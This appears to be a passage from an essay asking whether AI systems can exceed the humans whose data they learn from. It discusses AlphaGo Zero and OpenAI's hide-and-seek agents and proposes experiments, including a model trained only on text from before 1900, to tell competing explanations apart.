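One reason a model can outplay the players it learns from is that different players make different mistakes. If 101 players each have a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two moves, and they choose independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. A model that learns the most popular move can therefore beat every individual player. But this method can't correct a mistake that most players share. When Zhang and colleagues used games by players rated up to 1500, the model no longer did better than those players.

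A system that does somewhat better than human experts might still be limited by its data. Progress on problems where the usual human answer is wrong, or where nobody has an answer, would be clearer evidence that it isn't.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared learning Go from people with learning it without them. One neural network learned to predict expert players' moves, and another, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. The first network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

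AlphaGo Zero surpassed human level at Go without learning from human examples. But, as with AlphaZero, the developers supplied the rules and the goal. Go also doesn't require language or cumulative culture, so AlphaGo Zero didn't have to develop them, and developing them may have been the rare step in our lineage.

A 2019 OpenAI experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, came a little closer. Simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes, walls and ramps. They learned only by playing and being rewarded for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. The researchers counted six successive strategies and counterstrategies.

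The agents learned to use tools without human examples, and each strategy gave them a reason to develop the next. But the designers had put useful objects in the world, and the agents didn't invent a language or keep building better tools indefinitely. The experiment suggests that simple tool use is easy to develop under the right rewards, as its repeated evolution in animals already suggested.

More informative experiments would give agents less help and run long enough to show where progress stops. Researchers would need to vary the computing power, the learning method and the environment, because a single failure could come from a badly designed environment. They would also need to let agents learn from earlier generations, so that culture could accumulate.

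| Result in systems without human examples | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| They stall at about the level of apes despite much more computing power, until researchers add a particular combination of abilities | Improbable innovation |
| They progress whenever researchers supply more hardware and energy, and stop when these stop increasing | Cost |
| Very different methods level off near human level, and more hardware doesn't help | Convergence on a shared limit |
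| Systems no larger than an ape's brain often develop technology that keeps improving | Convergence without a ceiling, or an easy last step that preemption or lost evidence has hidden on Earth |

Researchers can test the data barrier separately while still using human data. They could train a model only on text written before 1900, give it the results of later experiments and see whether it arrives at relativity or quantum theory. Modern text already contains these theories, so success by a model trained on it would prove little. The cutoff would leave much less training data, and researchers would have to keep later text out of it. If the model still worked out theories that its sources lacked, training on human data would not confine a system to what those humans knew.
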